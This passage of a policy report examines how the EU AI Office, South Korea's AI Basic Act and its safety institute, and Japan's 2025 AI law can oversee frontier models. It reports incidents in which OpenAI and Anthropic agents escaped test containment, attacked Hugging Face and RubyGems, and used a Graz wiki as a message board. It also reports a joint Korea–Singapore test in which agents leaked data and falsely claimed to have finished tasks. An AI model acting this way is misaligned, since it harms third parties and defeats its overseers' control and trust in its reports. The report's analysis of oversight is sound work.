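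The Commission does not seem to have opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic by 9 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that day that requests always come first and that it was "also" possible to open investigations. She is unlikely to have said this if a formal investigation were already open. Several news outlets had reported in October that the Commission had opened one, but they seem to have meant the requests.

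### Warnings in September

More incidents became public after the first requests. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a platform for sharing code.

That same day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was high time for these providers "to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents.

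The Commission had also confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. OpenAI probably met the requirement if it filed the report in early August, but might not have if it filed in September. Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

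The Commission also said in September that it was working on its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The trade publication etailment, citing the German technology site heise, reported this without giving an opening date or a budget. Having its own environment would give the Office more control over its tests, but would also make it responsible for containing models that had already escaped from environments built by their own developers. The Office might also have to hold copies of the models' weights.

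By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. ENISA cannot demand access to a model under Article 92, so the companies presumably agreed to provide it.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for testing before a model's release covers the incidents, because the attacks happened during tests. Whether they are right could determine how far the Office can act.

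A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed. The official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but said the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

This reading is appealing because an attack on a real company is no longer just research. Hardwareluxx also notes that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. But that exception seems to be meant for trials that a developer plans, not for an accidental escape. The official also has to explain how the duties for marketed models can apply to a model that nobody has put on the market, since affecting the market is not the same as being placed on it.

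The Commission has an easier argument when the model was already on sale in the EU when it was tested, because the developer already had duties for that model and an escape during the test is evidence of how well it was meeting them. The Commission could make a similar argument about a company's other models if they all share the same safeguards. That may justify asking the company questions, but a fine for the escape of an unreleased prototype would be much harder to defend. The EU courts have not yet ruled on the point.

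By signing the Code of Practice, both companies also promised to report serious incidents and fix their causes. That promise makes it awkward for them to refuse to answer questions, even if their lawyers believe the Act does not apply.

### The scientific panel and the November questions

In October, the Commission brought in its scientific panel, whose 60 members it had appointed in June. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities, according to the Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

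The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped human control. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the members about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent model evaluators. So the problem extended beyond the two companies that have received questions about it.

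In interviews at the time, she said competition was so intense that companies might release products they had not tested enough. According to cash.ch, she suggested that some companies' warnings about the dangers of AI could be marketing, but added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

By 9 November, every company that the Office had sent safety questions had replied, and the Office was analysing the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told DN and three other Portuguese outlets that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific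 panel holds second regular meeting* of 25 November says that the scientific panel contributed some of the questions, and that the Office asked for every instance in which a model had broken out of containment.

Virkkunen said the Commission was asking the new questions because, although the companies had filed incident reports, it did not have the full picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The reporting duty works only if the developer notices an incident and recognises it as serious. A company also cannot disclose undetected incidents in response to a request for information, but a demand for a complete list at least forces it to search its records. Anthropic found its three incidents through such a search.

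The Office was slow to ask for that list. The Hugging Face attack took place in July and the powers began on 2 August, but the Office did not ask for a full count until November. It may have waited because it was talking to both companies informally or wanted the panel's help in framing the questions.

The Commission's report of 25 November calls the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic the Office's "first enforcement actions" but does not say whether the companies had answered. It is also unclear whether any of the requests was made by formal decision, though the companies would have to answer either way. The Commission could have begun an evaluation without announcing it. But when the panel met on 23 November, its members were still working out the scope of their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.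 This suggests that the Office was still preparing its methods.

### The Office's means

The Office has put in place some of what it needs to supervise developers. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, Mätzler reports, and it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The whistleblower tool could be especially useful for incidents inside a company, because an employee may know about an escape that the company has not reported.

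It is less clear how many people do the work. The Commission's report on the November panel meeting gives no figures for staff or vacancies. Neither does its report *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, although the Office briefed that forum of outside interest groups on enforcement on 16 November. Neither report identifies any contractors that would run tests on biological weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control.

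Staff numbers matter because reading roughly thirty sets of replies and testing the doubtful claims in them takes much more work than sending the questions. Virkkunen acknowledged to TVN24 that the models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time. The scientific panel can supply some of the expertise, but most of its members have full-time jobs elsewhere.

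## What does Korea's AI Basic Act give its institute, and what stays with the ministry?

South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's institute a legal basis and a list of research tasks, but no power over developers. The Ministry of Science and ICT receives developers' safety reports, investigates suspected breaches, issues orders and imposes fines.

In November 2024, a National Assembly subcommittee merged twenty AI bills proposed by members into one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The merged act both supports and regulates the AI industry, so it has provisions on data centres, training data and start-ups as well as on safety.

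The Assembly amended the act at the end of December 2025, before it took effect. Some of the changes applied from 22 January 2026 and the rest from 21 July. They cover public procurement of AI, subsidies for people who have trouble using it, and venture capital for start-ups, among other things, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the amendment also created a legal basis for "AI research institutes". These are laboratories, separate from the safety institute, that universities and companies can set up with the minister's permission.

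Neither firm lists any change to the institute's tasks, the safety duty or the fines. The relevant articles also kept their numbers in the amended act, according to the English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Article 12 covers the institute, Article 32 the safety duty, Article 36 local representatives, Article 40 investigations and Article 43 fines.

### The institute's tasks

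Under Article 12 as enacted, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute but is not required to. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* more strongly describes the act as having "called for" the minister to establish, designate or operate such a body. The institute opened a month before the act passed. Because the act makes the institute optional, a future minister could apparently close it without asking the Assembly to repeal anything.

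The article gives the institute these tasks:

- defining and analysing the risks of AI;
- research on AI safety policy;
- research on criteria and methods for evaluating AI safety;
- research on safety technology and standards;
- international cooperation;
- support for carrying out the safety duty in Article 32.

The government can add further tasks by decree. Most of the list is research, and the third item covers how to evaluate AI but does not give the institute a mandate to evaluate a particular company's model. The institute can still test models, and the *Organization* page on the Korea AI Safety Institute's website lists safety evaluation and the infrastructure for it among the work of one of its three sections. But Article 12 does not require developers to provide their models, so the institute has no legal right to them and can test only what is publicly available or what a developer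 agrees to provide.

The act's list of tasks does not give the institute authority over the companies doing the assessments, although Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* suggests a stronger role when it reports that the institute will "oversee safety and trust-related assessments". ITIF, an American think tank that favours lighter regulation of technology, also seems to read Article 12 narrowly. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) asks the Assembly to amend the article so that the institute is authorised to evaluate AI systems after their release, monitor failures and publish its findings, which would make little sense if the institute already had that authority.

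The act's layout reflects the same division of work. The institute appears in Chapter II, on the system for promoting AI and building trust in it, alongside a policy centre and a presidential council. The safety duty is in Chapter IV, and the power to investigate is in Chapter V. When the act passed, the science ministry's press release of 26 December 2024 also described the institute as part of the "promotion system".

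The ministry could still bring the institute into its enforcement work. The institute's task of supporting the safety duty probably includes advising the ministry on developers' reports as well as helping developers. Article 39 also covers delegating authority and entrusting tasks, which might allow the minister to pass some work to the institute. In either case, the institute would be helping the minister use the minister's powers, and the minister could decide how much of a report the institute's experts saw.

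### Which systems carry the safety duty

Article 32 puts a safety duty on companies whose AI systems took more than a certain amount of computation to train. The act leaves the amount to an enforcement decree, which the government can change without a vote in the Assembly. Article 24 of the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains. The decree counts cumulative computation, which seems to include any reinforcement learning after the main training run.

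The figure follows an American national security memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper reported in September 2025 that no model had yet reached it, although the government expected some to do so soon. If training compute has kept growing at its recent pace, at least one model has probably reached it since.

The decree's two further conditions, on advanced technology and on serious effects, narrow the duty. Under the first, a system that was among the most advanced at its launch might fall outside the duty two years later, when newer systems had overtaken it, although it would be no less dangerous. The second limits the duty to assess risks to systems that threaten serious harm, but a developer can hardly know whether its system does so until it has assessed the risks. A developer that would rather not report could therefore decide that its system does not qualify.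 The EU's presumption of systemic risk avoids this problem.

It is also unclear how far the duty reaches beyond the company that trained the model. The act distinguishes developers from businesses that build products on other companies' AI, but the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out in 2025 that the act's obligations applied to both. A small Korean firm selling a service built on an American model could not assess how that model was trained, so in practice the duty has to fall mainly on the developer.

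"High-impact AI" is a separate category from high-performance AI, and the act defines it by its use. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including medical devices, nuclear facilities, loan and job decisions, and the marking of schoolchildren's work, and the government can add others. A simple program that sorts job applications can be high-impact AI even if it took very little computation to train. Companies that offer high-impact AI must have plans for managing risk and explaining results, put people in charge of supervising the system, and keep records for five years. A frontier model used to assess loans could fall under both these duties and those for high-performance AI.

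### What the developer must do and report

Article 32 requires a developer of high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, so the developer should begin its assessment well before release. The developer must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. It then submits the results of both to the science minister.

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes draft rules in which ministerial notices below the decree would specify what companies must document and when they must file it. Guidelines below the notices would offer checklists, examples and forms. They would not be binding, but the ministry intends them to shape how companies comply.

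The ministry therefore learns about a system mainly from the developer's account. An expert at the institute who doubted a reassuring test result would want to repeat the test on a version without safeguards, but Article 32 does not require the developer to supply one. The article also lets the developer release the system without waiting for the ministry to approve the report.

### Investigations, orders and fines

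Under Article 40, the ministry can open a fact-finding investigation when it finds or suspects a breach, or when it receives a report or complaint, as Shin & Kim explained when the act passed. It can investigate breaches of the duties to label AI-generated output, to keep high-performance AI safe and report on it, and to manage high-impact AI.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ministry can require a company under investigation to hand over relevant data, and can inspect its premises, business records and other materials. The European Commission cannot inspect premises in a case about a general-purpose model. But the Korean power is aimed at documents, and the act has no equivalent of the EU's rules on testing models. The ministry might argue that a model counts as relevant data or material. A developer would probably reply that a power to examine records does not extend to running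 thousands of tests on its product.

If the ministry confirms a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct the conduct. For high-performance AI, it could order a developer to carry out a missing risk assessment or submit one it had withheld. An order to stop could be much more serious for a company than a fine, particularly if the ministry treated the continued sale of an unassessed system as part of the breach. It is unclear how far an order could go, because the Korean act, unlike the EU Act, does not set out a separate power to recall a model.

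Article 43 allows administrative fines of up to 30 million won, or about $21,000, which is very little for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Only some breaches lead straight to a fine:

| What the company does | What the ministry can do |
|---|---|
| Fails to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI | Fine it |
| Fails to appoint a required local representative | Fine it |
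| Fails to label AI-generated output | Order it to comply |
| Fails to assess the risks of high-performance AI, or to report the results | Order it to comply |
| Disobeys an order | Fine it |
| Refuses an inspection | No separate fine |

The ministry can thus fine a company at once for failing to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot. If a company breaches the safety duty, for example by never checking whether its most powerful system could help with an attack on a power grid, the ministry must first investigate, establish the breach and issue an order. It can impose a fine only if the company disobeys.

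Lawyers disagree about the last row of the table, on whether refusing an inspection can be fined. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) includes "refusing government inspections" among the grounds for a fine. The Future of Privacy Forum lists only three grounds: disobeying an order, failing to notify users, and failing to appoint a representative. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives the same three, citing the first paragraph of Article 43. The shorter list is the better reading, so refusing an inspection is not punishable in itself. That list follows the article ground by ground, whereas Cooley mentions inspections together with orders.

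This leaves a gap in the ministry's powers. If a developer has not filed its report, the ministry can see that from its own files and order the company to submit one. If the developer has filed a misleading report, the ministry may need the company's internal records to prove the breach. A developer that kept inspectors out would be withholding the evidence needed to justify an order. The ministry might order the company to cooperate and fine it for disobeying that order, but the company could object that orders exist to correct breaches and that the ministry had not yet established one.

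### The grace period

The ministry has also promised to use these powers sparingly at first. Start-ups had objected to the investigations in particular, and The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported in April 2025 that the government might add exceptions by decree. The newspaper's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon* reported that in October the lawmaker Hwang Jeonga asked for three years without investigations or fines for start-ups, and that Bae, the science minister, said he was considering a grace period. The ministry settled on at least one year of guidance before any fines, for businesses in general.

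According to Shin & Kim, the grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The ministry will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances, such as serious social problems involving loss of life or violations of human rights. The ministry can decide which circumstances qualify, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not.

The ministry set a minimum length for the grace period on fines but no end date. Cooley describes the period as one year, and Shin & Kim as at least one year. If the year runs from the day the act took effect, the earliest end is 22 January 2027, so the grace period still applied in early December 2026. Fines may not begin then, because the ministry kept the option to extend the period.

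Developers' duties have applied since 22 January 2026. A developer of high-performance AI has to assess the AI's risks and send the results to the minister, and a help desk answers companies' questions about how to comply. But a developer that ignored this duty during 2026 was unlikely to be investigated, let alone fined.

### Foreign developers and their representatives

The act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The developers most likely to have trained a system with 10^26 FLOP are in the United States and China, where Korean officials cannot easily inspect records in person. The act therefore requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative with an address in Korea.

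Under Article 36 of the act and Article 29 of the decree, the duty applies to a company that has no address or place of business in Korea and meets any one of these conditions:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $690 million) in the previous year.
- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services in the previous year.
- It had more than a million Korean users a day on average over the last three months of the previous year.
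- The ministry has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

The representative submits the results of the developer's safety measures to the minister. It also asks the ministry to confirm whether a product counts as high-impact AI, and helps the company meet its duties for such products. The US International Trade Administration's guide, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, advises American companies to check their compliance before launching a product in Korea.

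The last condition lets the ministry cover smaller companies, but only after it has fined one of them without a representative's help. A large developer easily meets the other conditions. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 0.003% of revenue, so the fine alone gives it little reason to comply.

A company could also appoint a representative in name only. Korea's data protection law has a similar requirement, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that foreign companies met it by appointing unrelated third parties, which a lawmaker called "formal" compliance. Korea tightened that law in April 2025, so that a foreign company with a Korean business unit has to appoint that unit, and its headquarters must supervise the representative. If companies appointed unrelated third parties under the AI act, the ministry would have a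 contact who could not explain how a model behaved in a test.

### Is the act too heavy or too weak?

Industry groups raised many of their objections in the autumn of 2025, when the ministry was consulting on the decree. The Business Software Alliance relayed fears that the act's duties would hold back innovation and discourage investment. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, asked for more precise definitions and raised "serious concerns" about the transparency rules, the process for deciding which systems are high-impact, and the impact assessments. Start-ups worried most about Article 40, under which a complaint can be enough to trigger an investigation. The time and legal advice needed to respond could cripple a small company even if the ministry found nothing wrong.

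ITIF objects more fundamentally to the safety duty, arguing that training compute does not reliably predict risk. It wants the Assembly to drop the threshold and have the institute test deployed systems in sensitive sectors instead. This would give the institute a stronger mandate than it has now, although ITIF wants less paperwork for companies. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on finding dangers after release. If a model can help design a biological weapon, the state would want to know before anyone could use it.

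The ministry responded to many of the complaints that the law was burdensome. According to Chambers, it held more than 70 rounds of consultation before publishing the draft decree, then added the grace period and the help desk. Its deputy minister for AI policy, Kim Kyeong-man, told reporters in January 2026 that the government was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". Article 32 is unlikely to affect start-ups, because they cannot afford to train a system with 10^26 FLOP. Their objections are stronger against the rules on labelling and high-impact AI, which apply to companies of any size.

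Other critics think the act demands too little. The Korean digital rights group Jinbonet worked on a report from the internet rights network APC (2025), which covers the controversy over the act and raises concerns about AI in welfare, including systems that monitor elderly people's health or look for benefit fraud. The report recommends stronger safeguards on privacy and consent. The act leaves gaps for people subject to such systems. It prohibits no uses of AI, exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and encourages but does not require companies to assess the effects of high-impact AI on basic rights.

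Some practitioners also find the act weak. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the draft decree by Min, a privacy counsel, contrasts the act with the stricter, EU-style law that many observers abroad had expected. The grace period has since strengthened that criticism because it suspends most investigations as well as fines.

The government replies that Korea has at least put safety duties for frontier AI into law, and it is true that most countries have not. Officials were wrong to call this a world first, since the EU's duties on models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025. The ministry can also reward companies for doing more than the act requires. For example, public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed for their effects on basic rights. A Korean company that depends on government contracts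 may care more about this priority than about a fine of 30 million won, though a foreign developer with few public customers in Korea probably will not.

Other Korean laws may apply to AI companies where the AI Basic Act does not. In February 2025, nearly a year before the act took effect, the Personal Information Protection Commission announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of data protection law. This may offer some reassurance to critics concerned about privacy, but a data protection authority has no mandate to assess whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

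## Which models does Korea's institute test, and how does it get them?

Korea's institute tests models that are already public and models that Korean companies agree to supply. The science ministry said in Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) that the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, none of them before release. The newspaper also reports that Korea has no legal or institutional channel for the state to receive a model before release.

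In May 2026, the institute published a list of the 42 models it tested from January 2025 to April 2026. ZDNet Korea reported in June that the list includes the models and the subjects of the tests but no results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many attempts the testers made or which models did badly.

The institute's tests include offensive hacking. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026), based on a visit to the institute, describes tests of recent Korean and foreign models for risks to cybersecurity and national security, and for risks from agents that act on their own.

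### Kakao's models

The first model with published test results was Kanana Essence 1.5, from Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app. The ministry released the results on 29 December 2025. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), the testers used Korea's own evaluation tools, and Kanana scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model.

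The institute ran the test with the ministry and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body, and Kakao cooperated. The result is modest evidence of safety. Both foreign models dated from 2024 and, according to Edaily, were similar in size to Kanana, which has only 9.8 billion weights. A good score suggests that a small model usually answers dangerous questions properly, but it is weak evidence about the largest models, which are the ones that might give an attacker serious help.

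Kakao published another comparison in August 2026, but ran that one itself, on two small models from its Kanana-2 series. The company used AssurAI, a Korean-language test set with 9,560 items in 35 risk categories, including crime, violence and child protection. Another language model graded the answers against fixed criteria. Open Source For You reports that the larger Kanana-2 model scored 0.70, against 0.66 for Google's Gemma and 0.62 for Alibaba's Qwen. Kakao helped develop AssurAI with TTA and the university KAIST, so an independent tester should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

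On 28 September 2026, Kakao signed an agreement with the institute. The news agency Newspim reports that Kakao will supply models, agents and computing infrastructure, and that the institute will run the tests. They will start with language models, before and after release, and then move on to agents and to models that also handle images or sound. Finally, they plan to develop testing tools together. Kakao and the institute will review the results jointly and negotiate how much to publish.

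Some of this early testing may already have happened. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November that the institute had taken part in assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI into use. This could still be consistent with the ministry's August statement, because the Kakao assessment may have followed the September agreement, and an assessment before an organisation starts using AI can involve a model that is already public.

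### The state's own contenders

The ministry also runs a competition to build large Korean models, the "sovereign AI foundation model" programme. Four teams reached the end of its second round in August 2026: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-ups Upstage and Motif Technologies. They had developed their models in the first half of the year and recently released them publicly, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모 4개팀 AI 모델, 미 연구기관 ‘주목할 AI 모델’ 선정···소버린 AI 저변 넓힌다*.

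Kim said in the November interview that the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the programme, but he did not say which round they belonged to or what they found. It is also unclear how much they counted in the judging, because none of the scoring categories is specifically about safety. The judges gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. The news site iNews24 breaks down the benchmark points into 25 for a general index of ability from the company Artificial Analysis and 15 for tests by a Korean government agency.

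Safety may have counted in the experts' marks. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the experts liked LG's risk management, among other things. LG advanced with the lowest of the four scores on the Artificial Analysis index, 31, while Motif was eliminated with the highest, 47. Scores on that index clearly did not decide the outcome on their own, but the published marks do not show whether a poor safety result could have eliminated a team.

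The state supplied the teams with about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and planned to raise the number to about 1,000 in the second half. In return for the chips, the ministry could require every team to submit its model to the institute before release. Press accounts of the programme mention no such condition, and the institute could test the four models after their release without one.

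The institute has not published safety results for these models either. ZDNet Korea reported in June that industry observers suspected the institute was reluctant to show how far Korean models trailed those of the big foreign companies. The report included no direct evidence for that suspicion.

### A joint test with Singapore

On 15 June 2026 the institute published a much fuller report, on tests it ran with Singapore's AI safety institute in the first half of the year. The two institutes wanted to know whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work. The testers gave the agents normal instructions, without attacking or trying to trick them, and watched whether they looked up, passed on or disclosed information that they should have left alone.

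The agents made such mistakes even when they were good at the task. In many cases they appeared to understand a rule about data but then broke it. Some claimed to have finished a job without running the tool it required. A test that only asked a model what it *would* do with confidential data could miss both problems.

The report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so a company choosing an agent cannot use it to avoid the worst one. The developers do not appear to have had to provide special access. Kim said the institute would publish as much as it could from future evaluations unless the company concerned refused, and that it might still withhold some models' names. Companies could therefore prevent the publication of the most embarrassing results.

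The ministry nevertheless considers Korea unusually open. It told Money Today that hardly any public bodies had published evaluations of commercial models, and that Britain had done so only twice, jointly with the United States. This is hard to accept because the same article describes a British report on a pre-release test of an OpenAI model.

Korea's institute has also begun to exchange methods with Japan's. About 30 people from the two countries attended their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. They discussed how to test models but did not announce a joint test.

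### Agreements with the large foreign developers

In the spring of 2026, the ministry and the institute signed memoranda of understanding with three of the leading foreign developers. The reported terms are mostly about sharing knowledge:

| Developer | Date | Korean signatory | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | The ministry | Safety frameworks and test methods |
| OpenAI | 17 June 2026 | The institute | Test methods for high-risk fields; joint evaluations with the institute's Korean-language data |
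| Anthropic | 18 June 2026 | The ministry | Evaluation of models and agents, including simulated attacks; misuse in Korean; cyber threats |

None of the reported terms includes testing before release. In August, after all three agreements, the ministry said the institute had never done such a test. In November, Kim still described access to unreleased models as a problem to solve. He said companies do not ask for an evaluation just because the institute wants to do one.

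The agreements could still improve the tests. Models may behave differently in Korean and in English, so a developer that tests safety mainly in English could learn from the institute's data. The Anthropic agreement covers this problem, and the newspaper Asia Today reports that the company and the institute will "actively" pursue joint safety evaluations. That commitment leaves open which version of a model the institute will get, and when.

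Korean agencies have also obtained a restricted model as users. In May 2026, OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to use in defending their networks, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI brings GPT-5.5-Cyber to Korea in security push*. This gives officials experience with a powerful model, but the offer did not include a right for the institute to examine it for dangers.

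### Does any model fall under the safety duty?

The ministry does not appear to have declared any model, Korean or foreign, subject to the safety duty for systems above 10^26 FLOP. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026) reported in June that no model yet had to comply. The article calls this a "transparency" duty, but it describes the safety duty's threshold.

For the sovereign models, this is almost certainly right. A B200 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Even if one team had run all 768 chips at full speed for six months, it would have used only about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Less precise arithmetic can double the speed, but the total would still be only about half the threshold, so a team would have needed a great many chips of its own to reach it.

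The large American models are much harder to judge with confidence. Their developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and 박 notes that Korea needs the companies' cooperation to check. A statement that no model qualifies may therefore mean only that no developer has said its model does. A developer could also rely on the duty's two other conditions, and the ministry is unlikely to check during the grace period.

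In practice, then, the duty has not yet given the ministry a publicly known safety report that it could pass to the institute.

### Six evaluators and a small share of the budget

The institute would struggle to test many more models even if it could get them. It had only six technical evaluators in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). Edaily also found that the institute was well behind its British, American and Japanese counterparts in budget and computing power. If the team was about the same size throughout, 42 models in 16 months comes to seven per evaluator. That pace is possible with automated benchmarks, but it leaves little time for the long tests that agents require.

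Those tests also need more computation. Kim said a cyber evaluation can no longer consist of separate puzzles, because testers have to run an agent through a whole attack many times. He does not expect the institute to do all this work itself and wants specialist private companies to take on particular fields, such as dangerous chemicals or teenagers' addiction to AI.

The ministry planned to spend less than 30 billion won (about $23 million) on AI safety and trust in 2027, out of an AI budget of 9.43 trillion won. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) takes these figures from material the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained from the ministry. Performance and infrastructure would receive more than 6 trillion won, 224 times as much as safety and trust. The safety figure covers the whole field, so the institute's share is presumably smaller.

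The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) puts the science ministry's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won, almost exactly what the ministry had planned, but does not give the amount for safety. Lawmakers may have moved some money within that total.

The institute remains attached to ETRI, and the plans Kim described in November would not make it a separate legal body. He wants the government to build a test site where Korean companies could use the institute's machines and tools. The site would be cut off from outside networks so that an agent that misbehaved there could not reach anyone else's systems. The institute also hopes to open a website in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI. It has already recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers, and it will check their reports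 and share them with the companies concerned.

### Has the act widened the institute's access?

So far, the AI Basic Act has not changed which models the institute can test. Before the act took effect on 22 January 2026, the institute was already testing public models and had tested Kanana with Kakao's help. Its list of evaluations covers 16 months, about a year of which came before that date. Afterwards, the institute continued to rely on public releases and companies' consent.

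Kakao's promise to provide models before release is an improvement, but the safety duty cannot explain it, because Kanana is far too small to reach the threshold. The foreign developers also had commercial reasons to sign their agreements. OpenAI counts Korea among its ten largest markets, and Anthropic opened its Seoul office the day before it signed with the ministry. The act may have made all these companies slightly more willing to cooperate, but there is no direct evidence of that.

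Kim thinks the institute will need both diplomacy and new rules to get models before their release. He thinks the institute should supply the evidence, and companies and the government should decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions.

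## What does Japan's 2025 AI law let the state ask for, and where does its institute stand?

Japan's AI act lets the government ask companies for information, study harm that AI has caused, and advise companies on what to do about it. Companies "must cooperate", but the act sets no penalty for refusing. The act does not mention Japan's institute, which operates under government policy and agreements with developers.

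### A law to promote AI

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025) is the government's English version of the law. Under Article 1, the law aims to promote the development and use of AI to improve people's lives and help the economy grow. It addresses safety mainly through one of the basic principles in Article 3. That principle requires transparency and other necessary measures because AI used for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways may make crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement easier.

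The government's main worry was that Japan used too little AI. Slides that the Cabinet Office prepared in November 2025 describe not using AI as the greatest risk. According to the slides, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI in 2024, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. Private investment in AI that year was about $900 million in Japan and $109 billion in the United States.

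Officials therefore treated safety partly as a way to win over reluctant users. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office explained the bill in a paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, whose lawyers check bills before they go to parliament. The paper cites a poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about it, while about 70% of those who had never used it felt more worry. In this argument, misuse harms people and also discourages others from using AI.

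The paper's examples of misuse include training a model to write computer viruses, copying from pirate websites, faking a voice for fraud, and typing customers' data into a chatbot. All of these cause harm, but apart from the viruses, they have little in common with the dangers that testers of frontier models look for, such as help with making a biological weapon.

Parliament largely kept the same emphasis. When an upper house committee approved the bill, it attached a resolution, which the Cabinet Office has published. The committee asked the government to weigh the benefits of adopting AI and not only minimise risks. It also asked for more research on alignment, which aims to make AI act in line with human values and aims.

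The act has no separate class for the most powerful models. It covers any technology that artificially replaces human cognition, inference and judgement, and the systems that run on it. According to the drafting paper, this includes chips that speed up training and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. A frontier developer and a small firm that sells a scheduling tool therefore have the same duties. The experts who advised the government doubted that training compute was a good way to identify the most powerful models, because high capability no longer always depended on size.

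### The headquarters and the Basic Plan

The act created an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are its deputies, and every other minister is a member. It drafts national AI policy and coordinates the ministries. Under Article 25 it can ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents, opinions and explanations. It can also ask anyone else for help when it considers this "particularly necessary", which would include a developer.

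According to the drafting paper, two existing laws, one on science and one on the digital society, each covered only part of AI policy, and neither dealt with national security. Officials took the structure of the new act from a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which also combines principles, a plan and a headquarters. A law built on that model covers how the government organises itself in much more detail than what companies must do.

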